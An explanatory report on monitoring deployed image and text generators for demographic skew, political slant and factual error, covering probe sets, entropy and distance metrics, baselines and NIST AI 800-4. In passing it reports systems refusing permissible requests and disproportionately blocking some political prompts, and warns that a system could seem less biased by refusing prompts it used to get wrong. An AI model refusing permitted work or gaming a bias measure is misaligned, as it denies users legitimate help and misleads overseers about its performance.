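# Monitoring Deployed Generative Models for Bias and Error, and Updating Them

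## What monitoring after release involves

Generative AI systems produce images, text, audio or video in response to a request, usually written. Developers test these systems before release and have begun to monitor them afterwards, because a system that passed its tests can still draw nearly every doctor as a man or answer questions wrongly in daily use. Monitoring means measuring what a system produces once people are using it. Updating means changing the system when those measurements show a fault, then measuring again.

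Monitoring covers the whole deployed system, which consists of the trained model, its instructions, the software that rewrites requests, the filters, and the servers that run everything. Any of these parts can skew the output, and repairing the wrong one does little to correct it.

### A photo of a doctor

Testers usually look for bias with under-specified prompts, which leave out details that the system must then supply. For example, "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age, skin colour or country, but an image generator has to show most of them.

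In many current image generators, a language model first processes the user's request, following the developer's instructions (the "system prompt") on how to interpret and expand it. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested whether such instructions carry demographic assumptions. They ran 1,024 prompts through eight image models, ten images per prompt, and found more skew in the four models that process the prompt with a language model. Those four differ from the others in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. In a more direct test, the team removed the default system prompt. The model's internal encoding of neutral requests such as "a botanist" became less associated with one gender, while staying about as close to the original wording as before. The team also decoded encoded requests back into words, and the demographic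 attributes in those words matched the finished images 64% of the time.

Next, the language model writes a longer version of the request. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, the model does this automatically "for improved performance". In the guide's example, it adds a "warm, heartwarming style" to a user's request for a cat hugging an otter. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, written for customers of the now retired DALL-E 3, lists more diverse images as one aim of rewriting.

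In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) combined 280 everyday scenes, such as a living room, with 31 pairings of a language and a country or region. They then examined how three commercial systems (DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5) rewrote each prompt. Rewritten prompts for the United States stayed closest to the versions that named no country. For Swiss and Nordic settings, the systems added at least one of ten characteristic words, including "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", to between 77% and 96% of prompts, whatever the topic.

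To find out whether the rewriting caused the stereotyped pictures, the team gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriter. Kangaroos became characteristic of the Australian images, and pubs of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, since the models produced bindis and curry from the original prompts too. The test covered one system's rewriter and four English-speaking settings, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

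The image model's text encoder then turns the words into numbers, and a second network generates a picture from them. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, that if the encoder links "doctor" mainly with men, it has narrowed the outcome before the second network generates anything. The second network can then exaggerate the skew of its training data. In one experiment the survey cites, the prompt "engineer" produced women about 10% of the time, although women made up 25% of the training examples.

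OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check that refuses forbidden requests before generation, and a separate monitoring model that examines the inputs and the finished picture and can block either. A request for a picture of a doctor will presumably pass, but other requests are refused, and the refusals can affect some subjects more than others. Smith and colleagues cite a system that responded to "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" with a notice about its content policy. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, while Imagen blocked nothing. Counting only the generated pictures misses these refusals.

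A developer who finds that a system depicts too many doctors as men cannot tell from the pictures alone which part of the system to repair. Retraining the image model may do little if the component that rewrites prompts has already added "he".

### Kinds of bias and kinds of error

Representational bias is a systematic skew in how a system shows or describes groups of people, including which groups it leaves out. It appears only across many outputs, so one picture of a male doctor is not a fault. It covers how many of the doctors shown are women, and also what a group is associated with. For example, Smith and colleagues describe a model that generated dark-skinned people for the prompt "a person stealing", which doesn't mention race.

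A system can also provide unequal quality of service, doing the same job worse for some users than for others. For *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "eggplant" and the Indian English "brinjal", and asked speakers of each dialect to confirm that the two meant the same. They scored how well each image matched the standard American wording. On short prompts, OpenAI's gpt-image-1 lost 5% of its score when the dialect word was British, and about 26% when it was Indian or African American English. Rewriting the prompts cut DALL-E 3's average loss from 24% to 18%. It halved the loss for Singaporean English but slightly increased it for African American English. The same rewriter that puts snow into Finnish scenes makes the product fairer for some users, which is a reason to be careful about switching it off.

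Political slant concerns text systems above all: answers that favour one side of a political dispute. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) breaks it down into five behaviours:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying that view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate;
- declining a political question without a valid reason.

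Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead compares how a model treats opposing views, which should receive equal depth, engagement and quality. The two standards can give different results. A chatbot that refused every political question from left and right alike would treat both sides equally but still fail the last item on OpenAI's list.

Developers can identify errors without comparing groups. A system may ignore part of the prompt. Some image models, for example, draw a woman feeding a boy when asked for a boy feeding a woman. A system may also produce historically false images, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. A chatbot may make false statements, and developers can measure how often this happens using realistic prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error,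 on anonymised prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic. A model may also refuse a request that breaks no rule. Serving faults arise in the machines and software that run a model. A misrouted request or a bad configuration can make the output worse even when the model itself hasn't changed.

### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

The same prompt gives a different result on each run. Microsoft warned its customers that both the prompt rewriting and the image generation vary in this way. Any test of "a photo of a doctor" therefore covers only a sample of the pictures that the prompt could produce.

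People also use a system in ways its testers did not try. Most evaluations of image generators ask for photographs, but *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) also tested storyboards and comics. Proprietary models gave biased results in 25.9% of photographs on average; the rate was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics. Testing only photographs would therefore understate the bias that users see in comics. Test prompts written by hand also cover only a small part of what users may type. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that searches for natural-sounding prompts with heavily skewed results, and it found that subtle changes in phrasing amplify bias dramatically.

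The users also change. Schools start using a tool that designers adopted first, and people who have learned what it does well start asking it for other things.

Even a good test answers a different question from monitoring. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to provoke forbidden pictures and ran them through the complete system; with the Sunburst version of the model, 1.09% ended in a violating image that the safeguards would have let through. The company adds that such figures do not represent how often these prompts arise in production traffic, meaning the requests real users send and the outputs they receive. (The results cover sexual content, hate, violence and similar categories. None of them measures how the system portrays women, or any other group, in response to an ordinary request.)

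OpenAI has measured political slant both on a fixed set of prompts and in production traffic. On the fixed set of about 500 prompts, the GPT-5 models scored roughly 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. From a sample of production traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes responses such as recipes and code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The fixed set is a much better measure of how often charged political questions get slanted answers.

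### Who can see what

Only the developer could have drawn that sample. Within the limits of its privacy commitments, it can see requests, rewritten prompts, filter decisions and outputs together, and it can inspect the model's internals. The developer sees less when another company builds the model into its own product, because it may not know what people use the model for unless that company shares the information.

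Such a business customer sees its own users' traffic and part of the system, but not other customers' traffic or the inside of the model. OpenAI, for example, returns the rewritten prompt along with the image. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains how to turn off Imagen's rewriter and says that customers receive the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words.

An outside auditor generally cannot see real use and has to send its own prompts and study the responses. Even this limited access can be lost. Rewritten prompts are available through the programming interface but not on the ordinary web pages, and Urman and colleagues had to drop xAI's image system from their audit when its rewritten prompts became unavailable. A public authority sees what companies volunteer and what the law lets it demand, for instance under the European Union's rules on post-market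 monitoring.

### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring after release is a repeating cycle. The developer starts by running a probe set, a fixed list of prompts that includes "a photo of a doctor", many times on one named version of the system. A grader, which is a model or classifier that labels outputs automatically, records the apparent sex of each person, and the results become the baseline for that version. A grader also labels samples of production traffic. The developer compares later measurements with the baseline to detect drift, a change over time in what the system receives or produces, and to distinguish it from chance variation. Someone then decides whether the fault is bad enough to act on and which part of the system to alter. The correction may be anything from one new line in the instructions to a whole retraining. The developer reruns regression tests on every update to check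 that the old fault has not returned and that nothing else has got worse. If the update fails in use, a rollback restores the previous version. Otherwise, the developer measures a new baseline for the updated version and continues monitoring.

### NIST AI 800-4 and the state of the practice

On paper the cycle is simple. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, published an account of how far practice lags behind: Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. It sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

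| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure |
| Human factors | whether outputs are of high quality and the system is transparent to people |
| Security | where attack or misuse is possible |
| Compliance | whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
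| Large-scale impacts | whether the system promotes human flourishing |

Bias has no category of its own. A serving fault clearly belongs under operational monitoring, but the example of the male doctors could go under functionality or under large-scale impacts, where the report places a participant's question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others. An organisation that assigns one team to each category could easily end up with no team responsible for bias.

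Rao and colleagues' main finding is that everyone agrees monitoring is needed, but trusted methods and standards for it are lacking. As one participant put it, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report draws on opinions and on passages from the literature up to June 2025. Because Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, their report is weak evidence about which techniques work, though it is good evidence of what practitioners find hard.

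Several of the difficulties bear directly on bias and error. Participants asked whether teams had set baselines at all, and wanted thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. They also complained that they lacked ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to grade against. Such answers exist for false statements but are slow and costly to obtain. In the doctor example, there is no single correct answer because the prompt is under-specified. Participants also found drift hard to detect, and one suggested it is even harder when a developer keeps intervening in the system it is measuring.

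User feedback is a poor way to detect bias and error. People ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones reply. A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may also be invisible to each of them, since a user who asks for a doctor and gets a man has no reason to complain. The remaining source is records of actual use, which raise privacy concerns. Participants wanted to know who was using a system, without identifying anybody, because the stakes are different when the users are children or hospital staff. The developers of Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study how people use its chatbot, describe a trade-off between privacy and the level of detail.

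## Choosing measures of bias and error and recording a baseline

Developers can avoid some of the privacy problem by writing the test prompts themselves. If they run the same prompts on every version of a system, changes in the results cannot come from changes in what users ask for.

The results depend heavily on the prompts in the set. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) described the people in images from an early trial as mainly white, young and female. In 2025, OpenAI ran its own list of prompts through DALL·E 3, and 86% of the people shown alone were male. Between the two, the company had changed the instructions for rewriting prompts to make the people shown more diverse, so the results don't describe quite the same system. But most of the reversal probably comes from the prompts, because trial users asked for whatever they liked, while the 2025 list contained requests such as "a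 doctor".

### Building a probe set

A probe set needs three kinds of prompt, because a change that improves the results on one kind can spoil another.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Under-specified | "a doctor" | Nearly every picture shows a man |
| Answer fixed by context | "the founding fathers" | The system adds variety that history rules out |
| Attribute stated | "a woman doctor" | The picture shows a man |

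In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's image generation after it produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes, as Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond Overcorrection*. Gemini failed on these prompts, which had a fixed answer, but it would probably have scored well on a probe set made up only of under-specified prompts.

Friedrich and colleagues built a 60-item set, DivBench, to test for both faults. Twenty items leave gender and race open ("farmer", "professor"), twenty fix the gender ("nun", "pope") and twenty fix the race ("samurai", "Maasai person"). The team checked the fixed answers against Wikipedia and Wikidata, then generated 100 images per item. They scored each system on precision, the share of the classes it drew that were correct for the item, and recall, the share of the correct classes that it drew. On gender, a system that draws both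 men and women for "pope" has a precision of one half, and one that draws only men for "farmer" has a recall of one half.

Nearly all the models had high precision, but Stable Diffusion, Imagen, Flux and DALL·E had poor recall. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but was also the most prone to adding variety where it didn't belong. It still came first on the score that combines precision and recall, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

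Someone has to decide which prompts have fixed answers, and people can disagree with those decisions. DivBench treats "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office, but a user may want a picture of a fictional president for a novel. It also lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, which is hard to defend. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) instead ties its prompts to real historical events. Its automated pipeline looked up who took part and produced 756 groups of participants whose race or gender make-up is documented.

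Prompts that state an attribute work best when paired with prompts that leave it open. *DIMCIM* (2025) calls the measure for open prompts "Does-It" and the measure for prompts that state the attribute "Can-It". If "a doctor" rarely produces a woman but "a woman doctor" always does, the model can draw women doctors but rarely does so by default. Adding a line to the instructions for rewriting prompts might be enough to fix this. If "a woman doctor" fails too, changing the instructions is less likely to help.

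The mix of under-specified prompts can also mislead. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on that image model, warns that a set with as many stereotypically feminine prompts as masculine ones can give a biased model a good score. For example, all six open image models tested in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) drew every nurse as a woman, and five of them drew 92–100% of surgeons as men. Given equal numbers of nurse and surgeon prompts, those five would show men and women in nearly equal numbers overall.

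### Class shares, mixed outputs and entropy

The simplest measure is the class distribution: the share of images that the grader puts in each class. If *n* images contain *n*ₖ in class *k*, then

*p*ₖ = *n*ₖ / *n*

For example, *GLEaN* (2026) used more than 1,000 images per prompt and reports 90.7% men and 9.3% women for "a doctor", and 56.7% men and 43.3% women for "an activist".

The frequency of mixed outputs is calculated across prompts:

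*M* = prompts whose images fall into more than one class / all prompts

A single woman among twenty doctors is enough to make a prompt count as mixed.

Normalised Shannon entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the *K* available classes:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *K*, summing over all *K* classes

An empty class adds nothing to the sum. *H* is 0 when every image falls in one class and 1 when all classes have equal shares. Calculated from the *GLEaN* figures, *H* is about 0.45 for the doctor and 0.99 for the activist. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) subtracts *H* from 1 to get a concentration score, which it averages over several attributes.

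### OpenAI's results for 4o image generation

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with 4o image generation, which is built into the language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares the two on under-specified prompts for one person, such as "a happy person", and for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI used 20 images per prompt to calculate the frequency of mixed outputs.

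| Measure | DALL·E 3, one person | 4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male / female | 86% / 14% | 79% / 21% | 61% / 35% | 56% / 44% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Mixed by gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
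| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Mixed by race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Light / medium / dark / very dark skin | 90 / 10 / 0 / 0% | 59 / 29 / 12 / 0% | 88 / 9 / 3 / 0% | 62 / 24 / 15 / 0% |
| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Mixed by skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

(DALL·E 3's gender shares for groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI says it scaled the figures to total 100%.)

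The newer system scored better on all six pairs of summary figures, and it improved more on race and skin tone than on gender. But the share of East Asian people fell by more than two thirds, and neither system produced a measurable share of Southeast Asians. Even so, entropy rose, because it doesn't depend on which groups gain or lose.

OpenAI also tested prompts with a predictable answer, such as "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person". The people pictured had the expected attributes 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with 4o, so the extra variety did not reduce historical accuracy on this test. OpenAI calls the test saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to improve, but it could still show whether a later version gets worse.

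The reported gender entropy of 0.27 is lower than the class shares imply. Pooling all the pictures of single people gives a 79/21 split, which has an entropy of 0.74. OpenAI most likely calculated entropy for each prompt and then took the average, though it doesn't say so. The reported entropy for race is also lower, at 0.36 compared with about 0.53 for the pooled shares.

An average entropy of 0.27 means that most prompts were very one-sided. For comparison, a prompt that produces nineteen men and one woman has an entropy of 0.29. Some prompts also produced mostly women, which the pooled shares don't show. With two classes, entropy is never less than twice the smaller share, so the smaller share averaged at most 13.5%. Women made up 21% of the pictures, so they must have been the majority for some prompts. Adding women to every prompt would therefore make some of the system's stereotypes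 worse.

The frequency of mixed outputs needs just as much care, because it rises with the number of images generated per prompt. Suppose a prompt produces a woman 5% of the time. The chance of at least one woman in 20 images is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the prompt will usually count as mixed despite being heavily skewed. With 100 images the chance is over 99%. If the number of images increases between two versions, the model will appear to improve even if it is exactly the same.

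These measures can change by very different amounts. In Google's figures, the masculine share on general prompts for people fell only from 67.3% to 62.5% between Imagen 2 and *Imagen 3*, while the share of prompts that produced a single gender fell from 50% to about 15%. Google also generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and looked at age and gender together. Of the people who looked female, 86% appeared to be under 35, compared with 60% of those who looked male, a difference that separate totals for age and gender would not have revealed.

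### Which target?

None of these measures can show whether 79% is too many men, because that depends on the target chosen. People disagree about the target for reasons that more data won't resolve.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its data doesn't imply a single "correct" balance, and in the same document named entropy and the frequency of mixed outputs as its key metrics for progress on gender. Entropy is highest when the classes are equal, so a developer who tries to raise it on every prompt is in practice aiming for equal shares, even if the developer says no single balance is correct.

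| Target | What it implies for "a doctor" | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Half women; about 14% for each of seven racial groups | Resembles no country's population |
| Population | In the US, 50.5% women and 57.5% non-Hispanic white | Somebody must choose the country |
| Workforce | The make-up of practising doctors | Carries past exclusion into new pictures |
| User's locality | Different doctors in Lagos and Oslo | Needs the user's location, and the picture may be for somewhere else |
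| Context | Follow clues such as a named hospital or century | Gives no answer when the prompt has no clues |

(The US percentages are Census Bureau figures for 2024, as reproduced in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026).)

The choice between a population target and a workforce target matters more for some groups than for others. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a tool that asks a language model for the demographic make-up of an occupation, with sources and a confidence rating, and then writes prompts in those proportions. In the paper's example for a doctor, the tool returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian and 5.8% Black. The US population is 6.5% Asian and 12.6% non-Hispanic Black, so moving from a population target to a workforce target would roughly triple the target share of Asian doctors and halve that of Black doctors. This is only an illustration,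 because the workforce figures came from a language model and the categories don't match exactly, but the direction of each change is clear enough.

To measure the distance from a declared target with shares *q*ₖ, Nizam and Davis use

*E* = (*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + … + (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)², again over all *K* classes

*Beyond the Prompt* gives the share of women among British surgeons as 17%. If a system draws women in 17% of its pictures of surgeons, the same pictures have an error of 0 against a British workforce target and 0.22 against a target of equal shares.

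A workforce target is appealing because the pictures are hard to call unrealistic, but it can't be applied to prompts such as "a happy person", for which no statistics exist. For those prompts, Nizam and Davis use equal shares of six skin tones unless the user chooses otherwise. A workforce target also makes the pictures reproduce past patterns of who got the job. Google set a different aim for Imagen 3, that its images should reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". Most people would accept that aim, but it sets no numerical target. OpenAI eventually aims to tailor under-specified prompts more closely to the user's location. It had already acknowledged in its 2023 card that its defaults might not match the demographics of any region.

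Developers can act on the worst cases before resolving the dispute over targets. In *Beyond the Prompt*, women made up at most 8% of the surgeons drawn by five of the six models, which is too few whether the target is equal shares, a population target or the British workforce figure. When all the plausible targets lie on the same side of the measured value, developers can at least agree on the direction of the correction. Choosing a target becomes urgent when the measured value falls between the plausible targets, for example at 30% women.

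Nizam and Davis measure skin tone in pictures rather than race, because race is a social category that a grader can't reliably judge from appearance. OpenAI's racial shares depend on inferring race from pictures, so its skin-tone figures are probably safer to track.

### Prompt fidelity

When the user states an attribute, there is no target to argue about. Prompt fidelity is the share of stated attributes that the picture shows correctly:

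*F* = stated attributes drawn correctly / stated attributes checked

The rule for prompts that specify a person's race or gender can override the rule for context. OpenAI expects its model to follow these prompts even if the result is historically inaccurate. For example, a pope drawn as a woman is an error if the user typed "a pope" but correct if the user typed "a woman pope".

The best detailed figures are for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) examined 430 of its pictures of museum curators and of women in cultural professions. The model got 15.6% of 710 stated attributes wrong, but the error rate varied widely by attribute. Glasses were wrong in 7 of 172 cases and age in 28 of 74. The model often drew "middle-aged" people as much younger. An earlier study that Spennemann cites found the wrong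 gender in 6.3% of 79 images whose prompts had specified it.

ChatGPT wrote this study's prompts for DALL·E 3, so the figure covers only the last stage and excludes any details ChatGPT dropped from the user's request. ChatGPT also judged the ages, which makes that result less certain than the one for glasses. For monitoring, the developer should compare the finished picture with what the user typed, and keep the rewritten prompt to see where a detail went missing.

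### Political bias in text

A text system needs a different kind of probe set because an answer can show political slant in what it leaves out or how it treats the person asking. OpenAI's October 2025 test has roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, which are drawn from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one assumes that the country "is being invaded".

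The model GPT-5 thinking then grades each answer on five axes, one for each behaviour that OpenAI counts as political bias, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI wrote reference answers that illustrate its standard and used them to check the grader. The older models' worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral questions produced little or no bias, emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions had the strongest effect.

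The definition of bias is the most contestable part of the test. OpenAI derived it from its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, so the score measures how well ChatGPT follows company policy. Someone who thinks a chatbot should give its opinion when asked would not count doing so as a fault. The axis for one-sided coverage applies only where several "legitimate" perspectives exist, and political disputes are often about which perspectives are legitimate. A model that gave a fringe view equal space could do well on this axis while misleading its users.

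The design has weaknesses too. GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers along with those of other models, and it may not detect a slant that it shares. The five questions on a topic also differ in more than their slant. On young motherhood, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged conservative version asks why young women "are brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. A gap between those two scores could arise because one question is harder to answer well. Anthropic's approach compares a model's treatment of opposing views, so it is better suited to showing whether the model treats left and right equally.

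The published results cover US English and exclude web search, although the choice of sources can easily slant an answer. OpenAI reports early signs that the same five axes apply in other regions. If they do, the test could be used there, but the scores might not be as low.

Even OpenAI's reference answers don't score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret on its own. The test is more useful for comparing one version with the next under the same grader.

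### Recording the baseline

Any such comparison depends on what the developer wrote down the first time. A usable baseline includes:

- the model version, system prompt, rewriter settings and image settings;
- the exact prompts, their language, the date and the number of images for each;
- the grader's version and instructions;
- the count in every class for every prompt, with refusals and unclear images counted separately;
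- the rewritten prompts and the outputs themselves.

The system prompt and the rewritten prompt belong in the record because they can introduce the skew. One expansion that Park and colleagues reproduce turned an aide into "a professional woman in her late 40s" before the image model had drawn anything. Keeping the images lets the developer relabel them when a better grader becomes available. Without them, the developer couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the system or only from the new labels.

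*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotyped defaults, recommends using graders from two model families and publishing how often they agree. Its own two graders agreed on 77% of images. It also recommends using at least three seeds, the numbers that start the random part of image generation. Two single-seed runs correlated at only 0.62, while the average of three seeds had a reliability of 0.83. If a generator refuses 20% or more of the prompts about race or religion, the benchmark recommends comparing it only on the prompts it answers and reporting the refusal rate beside the bias score. Without that rate, a system could appear to improve by refusing the prompts it used to get wrong.

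Full counts matter because a summary can stay still while the pictures change. If a prompt goes from 70% men to 70% women, its entropy is exactly the same. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares, does register the change:

*TV* = ½ (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + … + |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|), over all *K* classes

Here *q*ₖ is the share in the baseline, and the distance is 0.40. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare 14 pairs of image models, each a slower model and its faster replacement. It looked mainly at details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of a car. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, entropy hardly changed but the distance was at least 0.30. Two of the fast models produced less grey and more warm colours than the originals, and another did the reverse.

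Yin and colleagues use the older model as a point of comparison without claiming that it was fair or correct. This lets a developer record a baseline immediately, while people still debate the targets. Small samples inflate the distance, so two runs of the same version will usually show a distance above zero.

### What developers publish

Google reported detailed demographic results for Imagen 3 in 2024, including the skin tones, ages and genders it produced across 140 professions. Its model cards *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) contain no such results. They report how human raters ranked the models on tasks such as editing and text rendering, and describe regression sets built from popular uses of earlier models. The two 2026 cards list a diversity check, but it concerns the style of non-natural images.

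Google may well measure more than it publishes, but quality scores can't replace the missing figures. In the comparisons by Yin and colleagues, changes in five standard measures of quality and variety each explained less than 5% of the variation in how far the colours shifted. A replacement model can also keep its ranking with human raters while generating images of a different mix of people.

OpenAI has become less open about this as well. In March 2025 it promised to keep improving demographic representation "in the coming months". OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, has no demographic figures, and neither does the September card for Images 2.5, so readers can't tell from either card whether ChatGPT still draws almost four men for every woman. The September card does compare the new models with Images 2.0 on forbidden content, category by category and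 with significance tests, so the company clearly knows how to publish a comparison with a baseline.

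## Sampling and labelling what the system produces in use

A probe set shows how a system handles requests its developer anticipated. How often people encounter a fault depends on what they ask for, so developers also need evidence from real use. Someone has to label that evidence before anyone can count the faults in it.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it shows well | What it misses |
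|---|---|---|
| Random sample of production traffic | How often a fault reaches users | Rare faults, unless the sample is very large |
| Scheduled probe runs | Whether the same prompts now give different results | Requests that nobody put on the list |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Failures that annoy the user at once | Faults the user can't see or doesn't mind |
| Complaints | Serious or unexpected harm, in the user's own words | People who don't know they can report it, or find it too much trouble |
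| Incident databases | Failures at many different companies | Failures that never reached the news |

Only the random sample can show how common a fault is, because every output has the same chance of entering it.

Ratings and complaints rarely reveal representational bias, because each user sees too few pictures to detect it, even when looking for it. If a system draws men in 80% of its pictures of doctors, a user who asks for three will get three men about half the time, but a system with no skew would also do this one time in eight. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, warn that biases linked to users' names could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate "even if they are undetected by any single user".

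User reports are more useful as a source of difficult test cases than as a measure of how often a model makes errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response. OpenAI notes that these conversations are not a representative sample of traffic, so the results can't show how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong.

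Incident databases have a similar problem on a larger scale. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said that the databases depend heavily on news coverage, and each database also applies its own criteria. A database can therefore record one shocking picture but miss the bias in ten thousand ordinary pictures of male doctors.

OpenAI also combines real requests with a controlled comparison. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took de-identified conversations broadly representative of an earlier model's traffic, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied. The method is still experimental. When OpenAI replayed conversations using the earlier model, the rates differed from those in the real traffic, and the company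 says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

### Labelling the people in a picture

Developers can have outputs labelled by people, by a classifier trained for one fixed task (such as judging gender from a face), or by a general-purpose AI grader that follows written instructions. Only software can label millions of outputs, but people still have to set the standard. A doctor in a generated image has no gender identity or ancestry, so a label can only record how viewers perceive the picture. This is why audits refer to "perceived gender". Many tools offer only "man" and "woman", so they label an androgynous face as one or the other.

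Skin tone seems easier, because software can measure colour directly. But the colour of the pixels also depends on lighting and make-up. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, and measured the main face in each as follows:

1. Adjust the contrast, then correct the overall colour using the brightest part of the background as white.
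2. Mask out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
3. Group the remaining pixels by colour and average the largest groups.
4. Find the closest match on each of three published skin-tone scales.

The Fitzpatrick scale has six skin types. It originally described how skin reacts to the sun in mostly white populations, and it represents darker skin poorly. The Monk scale has ten tones and covers the world's range of skin tones better.

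Neither scale corrects for lighting. In experiments that Balestri cites, lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step. The two generators he tested differed by less than that on two of his four prompts, under 0.7 of a step on average. His colour correction reduces the effect of lighting but can't remove the effect of make-up. The women in the pictures measured darker than the men, which he attributes at least partly to blush and other warm-toned make-up. If an update made the lighting in the pictures warmer, a monitoring team could mistake the result for a change in who the system depicts.

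Two labels for the same pictures can also conflict. The face classifier labelled 38 of the 1,600 people from GPT Image 1.5 as Black, yet the colour measurement put only about four in Fitzpatrick type IV or darker. Someone would have to look at the pictures to check whether the classifier was wrong, the colour correction lightened dark skin, or the pictures showed light-skinned Black people.

People disagree about skin tone too, and Balestri's review of earlier work notes that many studies did not account for this. A developer should have several people label each picture, allow "unclear" as an answer and keep every label. If five people split three to two on a face, the picture is ambiguous, and recording only the majority label would hide that.

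### Checking AI graders against people

AI graders can answer questions that a fixed classifier can't, such as whether two answers differ in a stereotyped way. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to study this in ChatGPT. They collected 1.1 million English prompts that subscribers wrote in late 2023 and early January 2024. For each prompt, they generated new answers as if the user had a typically female or typically male name, and GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs.

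At first, the grader, GPT-4o, labelled almost any difference between the answers a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same label after the team swapped the names, which was inconsistent. The team reduced the problem by hiding who had received which answer. GPT-4o then had to work out which answer would be stereotypical for a woman and which for a man, or decide that there was no harmful stereotype.

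Some pairs look stereotyped purely by chance. If Mary gets a teaching project and John an engineering project, the opposite may happen just as often on other runs. The team therefore calculated a net rate:

*net rate* = share of stereotyped pairs − share of pairs with the stereotype reversed

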